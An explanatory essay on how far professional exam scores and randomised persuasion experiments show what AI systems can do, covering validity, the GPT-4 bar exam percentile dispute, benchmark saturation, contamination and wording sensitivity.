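# What exam results and persuasion experiments show about AI capabilities

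## What do a test score and an experiment measure, and what do they leave out?

Much of what people believe about the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rests on two kinds of evidence. Researchers give a system a professional exam, such as the bar exam that American lawyers must pass, and count the correct answers. Or they run an experiment in which volunteers talk with a system about a disputed question, and measure how far the volunteers' opinions move. In some of these experiments, AI systems have outdone expert human persuaders. Developers, regulators and employers then draw conclusions about work that no exam tests and people who were not in the studies.

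Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to write, translate or summarise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until it has picked up the patterns in the examples. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on selected material, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. A prompt is the input that a user or tester submits, such as a question.

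The same model can be used in quite different products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. This distinction matters because a tester may score the model alone, while the public uses the product. Deployment means people using a system for real purposes, outside a test.

### From a score to a consequence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Between a benchmark score, or the effect that an experiment finds, and anything that happens in the world lies a chain of inference:

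score or effect → ability → performance in use → consequences in the world

Inferring an ability from a test score requires assuming that the tasks call on that ability and that the scoring rule marks it correctly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present benchmark results as direct measurements when they are inferences that presuppose some theory of what being capable at a task means. A capability here is what a system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it usually does. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) that scores 82%. The score does not mean that the agent has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has established how well the scoring on several widely used benchmarks tracks the capability they are meant to test.

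Transfer means that success on a test or in an experiment carries over to deployment. It requires the system, tasks and working conditions in deployment to resemble those of the test closely enough, and often they don't. Scores depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing power the model may use to answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that testers often choose settings that differ from those of real products.

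Whether an AI's output has any effect in practice depends on people and institutions. Someone has to use the output, notice its errors and act on it, and it makes no difference if they would have reached the same result anyway. If a tool saves one employee an hour of drafting but adds an hour of checking for a colleague, it has changed little, even though it performed well. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes to track whether using AI creates value or only shifts the burden.

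Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that one cannot check each inference separately and then join them up, even when every separate study is sound. The paper gives an invented legal example. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when each question comes with the materials needed to answer it. Lawyers who review drafts from a research application catch 99% of the fabricated citations. Suppose that the application, when it searches for law, misses the controlling authority on 20% of requests. The exam never tested searching, and the reviewers looked only for fabrications, so a fifth of the final memos contain a serious gap even though both figures are true.

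Combining exam and experiment results can mislead even when the studies match. Reynolds describes several systems that handle the same requests under the same reviewers. Suppose a high-scoring system makes errors in 10 of 100 drafts and a low-scoring one in 30 of 100, and reviewers catch 36 of the 40 errors, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts one faulty memo per hundred from the high scorer and three from the low scorer. But the low scorer's errors might all be crude inventions that any reviewer would spot. The four missed errors would then all come from the high scorer, so the system with the better exam result would produce the worse final work. Applying the average catch rate to each system is safe only if we know that a system's score is unrelated to how easily reviewers spot its errors.

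Reynolds's remedy is to record, for every study, the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. An exam and a law firm's work can both be called "legal tasks" even though they differ in all five.

### Two kinds of validity, and the driving test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users claim it measures. External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, settings and times. The driving test illustrates both.

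According to the government's page *Theory test*, learner drivers in the United Kingdom must score 43 out of 50 on multiple-choice questions and 44 out of 75 on hazard perception, which involves spotting developing dangers in moving images. The multiple-choice part is a good measure of whether a person knows the rules of the road, but a poor measure of whether they will drive safely. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, testing rule knowledge appears to have no effect on crash risk, while a hazard perception test does appear to reduce it. When the United Kingdom introduced its theory test in 1997, attitudes and behaviour improved somewhat, but crash risk among new drivers did not fall. It fell slightly after the hazard perception test was introduced.

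The practical test does not seem to do much better, even though it takes place on a real road. British researchers compared new drivers who had passed without a fault with those who had passed despite minor faults, and found no difference in crashes over the first six months. SWOV acknowledges that this comparison leaves out people who failed, since they may not drive alone and so have no comparable crash record. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), a report on American licensing, calls practical tests "largely symbolic events". Even a realistic test can't do much to separate safe drivers from unsafe ones if almost everyone passes it. About 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts, and roughly a third of newly licensed drivers crash in their first year.

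A driving test and a driving record also differ because the test shows how well a learner can drive with an examiner in the passenger seat. Whether he later crashes on a Saturday night depends more on how he usually drives.

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds in other settings. SWOV cites Australian research in which people who passed a hazard perception test had 25% fewer crashes than people who did not. A British minister could not simply expect the same reduction from introducing such a test, because the roads and the learners differ. The minister would also need a different comparison, between drivers licensed with the test and without it, since careful people may be more likely to pass and would have crashed less anyway.

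Tests of language models also have problems with construct and external validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. On external validity, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions.

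### How a randomised experiment works

An examiner can score a model by counting its correct answers, without a comparison group, but an experiment on people needs one because opinions change for many reasons. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to a treatment group, which interacts with the AI system, or a control group, which does something else, such as talking about an unrelated subject. With enough people in each, the groups are similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured.

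Suppose the researchers ask everyone, before and after, how strongly they support a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Average support in the treatment group goes from 40 to 52. In the control group it goes from 40 to 42, perhaps because of something in the news, or because answering the same question twice makes people reconsider. The effect of the conversation is

(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 points.

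Without a control group, the researchers would have reported an effect of 12 points. Persuasion researchers usually call these percentage points, and they use the same unit for behaviour. If 4% of the control group and 7% of the treatment group sign a petition, the effect is 3 percentage points, even though the treatment group's rate is 75% higher.

The ten-point effect is an estimate, and a different sample of participants would have given a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Its width depends on how many people took part and how much they vary. If each group has 500 people and individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/500 + 20²/500),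 or about 1.26. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.5 points and an interval from 7.5 to 12.5. With 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about 2 to 18, which is compatible with either a trivial effect or a very large one. The interval covers only chance variation and does not account for a badly chosen question or an unusual set of volunteers.

Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers publish which outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it. Otherwise, they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that came out well. At the customary 5% threshold, about one in twenty outcomes will look like a finding by chance when there is no real effect.

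The National Academies report describes a real trial that follows this pattern. Researchers randomly assigned seven driving schools in Washington State to give their students either hazard perception training or videos about vehicle maintenance. All students took the same hazard test before and after, and they could also install a phone app that recorded hard braking, speeding and phone use at the wheel. The researchers then compared the change in one group's driving with the change in the other's, as in the calculation above. Research on AI rarely measures both test performance and real-world behavior in a single study, as this trial did. The trial's weakness is that, with only seven schools, one unusual school can skew the result.

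*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for stating such results without overstating them. For the invented example, it would read roughly as follows: among adults recruited online in one country, a ten-minute conversation with this version of the model raised average support by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 12.5), compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, measured straight afterwards. Claims about other countries, newer models or whether the effect lasts a month need further evidence. The same paper cites a finding that effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink to less than half their original size when other teams repeat the study, so a first result of 10 points is probably too high.

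Experiments can also measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The term's meaning varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the UK AI Safety Institute has tied uplift studies to people who mean harm, and OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that members of the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours or come across AI-written answers in an ordinary search engine. If they do, the two groups become more alike and the study will tend to understate the uplift.

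### Why the two kinds of evidence belong together

An exam measures how a model performs alone, and a persuasion experiment measures its effect on people. An exam can show, at little cost, which of thousands of questions a model gets right. But it involves no users, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's own accuracy did not reliably predict how well a person and the model performed together. In Reynolds's terms, a persuasion experiment can replace part of the chain, because researchers observe the effect on people directly and need no theory of the ability behind it. But it doesn't measure whether anyone outside a study would sit through the conversation, or whether they would do anything differently a week later.

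### Four stages of maturity

Maturity is how far a capability has come from a single demonstration to dependable routine use. Four stages are worth keeping apart:

1. Shown once. Somebody has got a system to do the thing, possibly on the best of many attempts and with a prompt tuned for the occasion. This proves that it can happen and says little about how often.
2. Repeatable in tests. Other testers get similar results on fresh tasks, at a known rate. A good exam score belongs here.
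3. Dependable in trials with users. Ordinary people, who ask vague questions and leave out important details, use the system for the task and do reliably better than a control group, or respond to it in the way the researchers predicted.
4. Routine in use. People rely on the capability in their daily affairs, and records of outcomes and errors show that it goes on working as models and users change.

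A capability can be widely used without having reached the fourth stage. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many of them were surely relying on abilities that nobody had tested beyond the second stage. Not every user needs a mature capability. A hospital can't accept a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but a fraudster who sends a million messages can, because he would still find 10,000 victims.

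## How well do AI systems do on professional exams?

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a successor to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers, legal blogs and law professors repeated the claim, and it is perhaps still the best-known exam result for a language model. The dispute that followed was mostly about the "top 10%" figure, which depends heavily on who marks the answers and which test takers the model is compared with.

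### The bar exam score of 2023

Most American states require lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Six half-hour essay questions are worth 120 points, and two 90-minute "performance tests" are worth 80. In a performance test, the candidate does a lawyer's task, such as drafting a memo, using only the documents and law that come with the question. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and a strong result in one part can make up for a weak one in another. About one in five candidates fails on the first attempt.

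In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. On the multiple-choice questions, which a program marked, it got 75.7% right. Students on the bar examiners' practice platform averaged 68%, ChatGPT got 49.2%, and guessing would yield 25%. GPT-4 did best in contracts (88.1%). It scored lower than the students in constitutional law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs. In torts, it got 64.9% and they got 71%.

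The written parts needed human graders. The researchers took the questions from the July 2022 exam and submitted each sub-question separately, because GPT-4 gave more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on a mark for each essay answer, guided by the successful answers that state bar associations publish. They also showed a selection of answers to peers, whose assessments were at least as favourable. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on each written part, or 70%, which gives 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 performance-test points. With 157 points from the multiple-choice part, its total was 297, above the pass mark of every state that uses the exam. OpenAI's own figure is 298. ChatGPT's total was 213.

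Two of the four authors worked for Casetext, a legal software company. According to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), Casetext had just launched a legal assistant built on GPT-4, so it stood to gain from a good result. But the authors published the model's written answers and the marks they gave them, so anyone could check them.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

A percentile is the share of a reference group that scored lower. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, does not publish percentiles for it, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from other data. In a footnote to an early draft of their paper, Katz and colleagues used a chart from a recent sitting to place GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile. OpenAI put the figure in the first paragraph of its GPT-4 research page. Its technical report lists sources for the percentiles on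 other exams but not for the one on the bar exam.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced the likely source of the 90th-percentile figure to a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, on which a score of 300 falls at that percentile. That comparison is misleading because most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters there passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

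Martínez therefore placed the same score in several groups:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from published charts, but Martínez calculated the other two. He assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve. He set its mean at 287.6, twice the official first-time average on the multiple-choice half, because examiners scale the written half to match. He estimated the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 at 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, or the 62nd percentile.

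The last row excludes candidates who failed. Out of 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score below GPT-4, and 31 of those score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those 31 leaves 69 candidates, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of them (62 minus 31), or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, the figure in his table for a score of 300.) The estimate for the written parts is rougher because it treats everyone with a low mark on those parts as having failed the whole exam, which Martínez acknowledges is implausible.

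These percentiles differ because they compare GPT-4 with different groups of test takers, not because any of them was miscalculated. Hardly anybody was interested in the comparison with the February group. People who read that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of test takers probably imagined a typical group of law graduates, or even practising lawyers, as a *Forbes* headline about beating "90% of lawyers" suggests. The last row is the relevant one for a comparison with lawyers, but even there the rank is a weak guide to ability, since candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark and have little reason to try.

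In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, rejected the criticism and stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, after which law students' learning may have suffered. Excluding high essay scores affects GPT-4's score, not the group they compared it with. Using later results might raise GPT-4's rank somewhat, but that doesn't justify using February results. They also said the final version of their paper would correct misunderstandings, and its abstract reports the score and the pass marks without a percentile. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) still cites the result as "approximately the 90th percentile".

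### How solid was the score itself?

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times, with several settings, and got an average of 75.6%, almost the same as the original figure. He had more doubts about the essay grading. Official graders use a detailed rubric and receive training. They first mark a common set of 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. The two authors had no rubric, reported no training in bar exam grading, and knew that a model had written the answers. They used sample answers from candidates who had passed as a guide, but nobody outside the examining board knows what marks those answers got.

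GPT-4's total was 28 points above 270, so only a large grading error would turn its pass into a fail. To lose that many points on the written parts, its average mark would have to fall from 4.2 to about 3.4 out of 6. Two experienced lawyers could conceivably be too generous by that much, but Martínez himself regards the pass as fairly safe. The percentile is much more sensitive to grading errors. If the true written score were only 9 points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on those parts.

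The wording of the prompt had a similar effect. When Martínez only told GPT-4 to answer the question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice items right. A prompt with several worked examples raised this to 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles for this part of the exam.

### Later exams, and less famous ones

Other professions' exams soon gave similar results. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, a study of three sittings of the written German medical licensing exam, found that GPT-4 got 85% of the questions right. Students averaged 76%, and the general pass mark was 60%. GPT-3.5, the previous model, got 58%.

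Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a wider test in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, covering 14 South Korean professional licences, including those for physicians, pharmacists, lawyers, patent attorneys and accountants. They collected 2,822 questions from recent exams, mostly from official government files, and scored the models' answers against the key. They also applied the official pass rules as far as they could, although some exams rely heavily on images. Most of these licences require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject.

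Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 of the 14 exams when it was allowed to reason at length before answering. No other model passed more than 10. OpenAI's o1 had slightly higher overall accuracy, 78.1% to Claude's 77.7%, but passed only 10 exams because the pass rule penalises candidates who do very well in most subjects but poorly in one. The leading models met the pass criteria for most of the medical licences but did badly on the legal ones. One likely reason is that Korean lawyers have to know Korean law, while much of medicine is the same everywhere. Hong and colleagues found that models did much better on translated general questions than on the Korean exams, and that the gap was especially wide in law.

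These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so today's systems may well pass exams that these failed. The individual scores are less likely to last than the general pattern, which is that passing the American bar exam does not imply passing the Korean one.

A high score is also more impressive on an exam that most people fail than on one that nearly everyone passes. In *Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took a Korean exam for energy management engineers five times. It passed every time, averaging 80.6 points against a pass mark of 60. Only 29% of human candidates pass, although we can't tell from the pass rate how well prepared they were.

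The exam for American nuclear reactor operators gave a much less favourable result. Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model (one that anyone can download and run) with 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They chose it because nuclear operators are often not allowed to send plant data to an outside company, which rules out the strongest commercial models. The test consisted of 14 multiple-choice exam papers on engineering fundamentals, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set between 2015 and 2021. A candidate needed 80% to pass, with no rounding up.

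Gemma got 51.9% of the questions right and passed none of the 14 papers. Letting it search official engineering handbooks raised its accuracy to about 62% or 65%, depending on how the researchers divided up the text, but it still passed none. The researchers then trained it further on 3,577 questions from the Commission's question bank, with explanations written by a stronger model. With both this training and the handbooks, it got 79.8% right and passed 8 papers. The researchers had removed exact copies of the test questions from the training material, but reworded versions could have remained, because the Commission creates some exam questions by modifying questions in the bank.

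The model passed eight of 14 papers, or 57%, which is roughly what one would expect from a candidate right at the borderline. Each paper has only about 50 questions, so luck affects the result, and a candidate who gets 80% right in the long run will pass about 58% of the time. A utility would presumably want an adviser that passes every time.

### When everyone passes

*Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on sample exams for four privacy and AI governance certificates from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. These were multiple-choice practice papers that the researchers had bought, not live exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91.3%. The association keeps its scoring formula secret, but the researchers took about 83% as a certain pass. On the AI governance exam, nine of the ten models scored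 above that. The tenth, a small model from Meta, got 72.7%, which might also have been enough to pass.

An exam is saturated when the leading models all score so high that the results no longer separate them. On the AI governance exam, six of the ten models got between 90 and 93 of the 99 scored questions right. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 92 is about five percentage points either way, so their order is little more than chance. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, beat GPT-5 by one question, which is too small a gap to show which model is better.

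The paper overstates its results in places. Its conclusion claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on all four exams, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% on the one about American privacy law. The paper breaks down three of the exams by topic, and in all three the numbers of correct answers per topic often do not add up to the totals. The totals are consistent with the reported scores, however, and clearly show that the exams are saturated.

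Professional exams are particularly prone to saturation because they are designed to sort candidates near the pass mark, so examiners don't need questions that only the best tenth of the profession could answer. Hong and colleagues plan to use new questions every year, which makes it less likely that models have seen the answers in training but doesn't reduce saturation unless the new questions are harder. A saturated exam can still rule out weak models. For example, the small Meta model has low running costs but averaged only 65.3% over the four privacy exams.

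### What a pass establishes

Passing an exam shows that a model, with a given prompt and any tools it had, can answer enough such questions to meet the standard for human candidates. When others repeat the test and get the same result, as Martínez did with the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, the capability has reached the second of the four stages of maturity, repeatable in tests. This is a real achievement, because the best models available in late 2022 got fewer than half of those bar questions right.

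How much a pass shows about the range of a model's abilities depends on the exam's pass rule. GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the Uniform Bar Exam was high enough that it could have passed with considerably weaker essays, so the pass alone is weak evidence of its writing ability. The Korean minimum of 40% in every subject ensures somewhat more breadth but doesn't require mastery, because a candidate can get more than half the questions in a subject wrong and still qualify.

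Licensing bodies also rarely rely on one exam. A reactor operator must also pass a written exam about the particular plant and then an operating test, so Hwang and colleagues limit their claims to general engineering knowledge. Most American bar candidates have spent at least seven years in higher education, and many states add an ethics exam or a test of their own law. The pass mark is meant for people who have done all of this. A model that reaches it has met one of the profession's requirements, but that doesn't establish whether it can do a lawyer's daily work.

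An AI system may fail an exam because of how the testers used it, so a failure doesn't prove that the system can't pass. The original Gemma model failed all 14 reactor exam papers, but it passed 8 of them after further training on a single workstation.

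## Does a high exam score mean the same for a model as for a person?

Many people who hear that a model has passed a professional exam conclude that it could do much of the profession's work. Their argument has three steps:

1. People who pass the exam can generally do the work.
2. The model has passed the exam.
3. So the model can generally do the work.

This follows only if the exam works on models as it does on people. An exam tests a small sample of what a doctor or lawyer needs, which can be enough for people because of how they learn. A medical student gains knowledge, judgement and practical skill over the same years, so a test of her knowledge is also a rough test of the rest. She also works under senior colleagues, who can catch her mistakes before she practises alone. Even for people, the link between knowledge and skill can be weak, as the driving theory test showed. A model has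 not had those supervised years, and its knowledge may not come with the same judgement and practical skill.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) puts the point about people in formal terms. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write it wrongly, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding can answer entirely correctly. But if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misjudge other examples.

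To test this, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks of writing an example and 40% of the tasks of editing one. It also misclassified about 27% of ready-made examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

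Mancoridis and colleagues take it as true by definition that a person who passes a keystone can use the concept. Many teachers would doubt that stating a definition is a keystone, since students memorize definitions too. Professional exams also ask candidates to apply rules to cases. The experiment therefore casts doubt on inferring that a model can use a concept because it can explain it, but not on every inference from an exam. A model that gets 95% on a fair sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on more questions of the same kind. It is less clear that the model would do as well on other kinds of task, which are usually what an employer cares about.

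Inferring a model's abilities from its exam score can go wrong in at least four ways. The model may have already seen the questions, its answers may depend on how they are worded, it may lack skills that the exam doesn't test, or it may answer differently next time.

### Has the model seen the questions?

A student who sees the exam questions in advance can score well without knowing the subject. So can a model whose training data contains the test questions or answers, which is called contamination. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many test questions.

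To detect contamination, researchers can search the training data for long runs of words from the test, if the data are public. If the data aren't public, they can search the web instead, or hide part of a question and see whether the model reproduces the missing text. They can also check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the question's exact wording, or reword the question and see whether accuracy falls.

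*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) combined three of these checks on six models from 2024 and 2025. The questions came from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

- They searched the web for 513 questions. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences, as well as the correct answer, turned up in the top results. This was true of 13.8% of the questions.
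- They had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. One version used different words, and another described the key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. In law and ethics, the indirect versions cost 19.8 percentage points.
- They hid a wrong answer option or an important word in the original 513 questions and asked the models to fill it in. By this test, the average model had memorised 72.5% of the questions.

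The 72.5% is probably much too high. Language models learn by predicting words from their context, so they can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never seen. Reddy and Karmakar compare the models with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, which makes ordinary prediction look like memorization. They also estimate that contamination added about four percentage points to accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04) instead of measuring it.

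The rewording experiment is more informative, but it has problems too. GPT-4o reworded the questions, so any ambiguity it introduced would also lower accuracy, and it scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. The average loss on the indirect versions is 7.0 points in the breakdown by model and 11.5 in the breakdown by subject, although the two should nearly agree. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how their software read its answers seems more likely. They also reworded different questions from the ones they had searched for online, so they can't tell whether accuracy fell more on questions with online copies.

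A cleaner test uses questions that did not exist when developers collected their training data. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models did as well on new questions written by experts as on published ones. But the models got nearly every question in both sets right, so a difference would be hard to detect. Models from different companies also made identical errors on the hardest questions, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a right answer than it looks.

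*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 medical licensing exams. If half the questions came from each year and all the errors by Grok-4, the lowest scorer, were on the 2025 exam, it would still have answered about 91% of that exam correctly. The 2025 exam was new when these models came out, so memorised answers are unlikely to account for most of that score.

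### Does the wording matter?

A doctor who knows that the right response to a patient is reassurance shouldn't have much trouble if an exam replaces the option "reassurance" with "none of the other answers". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

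All six models did worse on the altered questions. The two "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, dropped least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, went from 80.9%, which would be a comfortable pass, to 42.6%, which would be a clear fail.

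Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the change also makes the question harder. A candidate can pick the right treatment by recognising it, but can safely choose "none of the other answers" only after ruling out everything else. People might do worse too, and the study had no human comparison group. It was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop in score runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points, so we can't tell whether the best model's weakness was trivial or serious.

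### What does the exam leave out?

An exam question about a patient usually supplies the age, symptoms, test results and anything else the candidate needs, so the candidate doesn't have to decide what to ask the patient or which tests to order. Examiners can leave those skills out because young doctors practise them on the wards, under supervision.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a test of six models on 1,273 exam cases run as simulated consultations. When the simulated patients were unbiased, the models diagnosed the cases about as accurately in conversation as in the written exam, with differences of at most six points. When the patients had cognitive biases, accuracy fell markedly in all six models. Only trials with real patients can show how much accuracy falls in practice.

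A multiple-choice exam also grades only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a case in which a model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. That answer would earn full marks on an exam, but in a hospital the same reasoning could lead to a wrong answer if the next patient differs on the point it got wrong.

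### Would the model give the same answer again?

A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently another time, whereas a doctor who knows the right dose of a drug today will probably still know it tomorrow.

*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* tested five models on each question ten times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 87%, GPT-4o 84%, and the other three between 64% and 73%, all above the usual pass mark of about 60%. The researchers took Claude's low standard deviation, 0.34, as a sign of consistency. But if every answer scores either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, which gives 0.34 for an accuracy of 87%. The other models' figures fit the same formula closely. These standard deviations only restate the accuracy and don't measure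 whether a model repeats its answers.

A model that averages 87% on an exam might get the same 87 questions out of 100 right every time. Or it might have an 87% chance on each question, in which case, if it took the exam ten times, it would get only about 25 of the 100 questions right every time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). Users could learn which topics to avoid with the consistent model, but the erratic one could fail on any topic. Testers could easily tell the two apart by reporting how many questions a model gets right every time.

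### How carefully do researchers check their tests?

For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark articles. They selected these from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, using a keyword search, then a language model, and finally their own reading. For each article, they recorded how it defined the ability being tested, which tasks it used and where they came from, how it scored the answers, and what evidence it gave that the test measured that ability.

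About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38% drew on human exams or other existing material. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest it is hard to tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. 53% gave any evidence of construct validity.

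These percentages describe what researchers reported, and a test can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The coding was somewhat subjective. When the team reviewed 46 articles twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the review covers conference papers, it also misses many tests that companies built for themselves.

The team makes eight recommendations. Test designers should define the ability, keep unrelated skills such as formatting from affecting the score, choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any material they reuse. They should also check for contamination and hold some questions back, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid.

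The advice on reused material matters most for exams. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. This is harmless for human contestants, but a model can do well on the contest and still make mistakes with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

### Scores that rise together

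A model's result on one test is a fairly good guide to its result on another, which would not be the case if high scores were mostly due to leaked questions and familiar wording. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared about 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. He compares this with the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, which led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose a general factor of human intelligence, or g.

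Such a pattern makes it possible to combine many tests into one index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers fitted the following equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

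The researchers then used the index to predict how long a task each model can complete at a given success rate, which the index did not include. They measured a task's length by the time people need for it. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data, so many scores together are better evidence than one exam.

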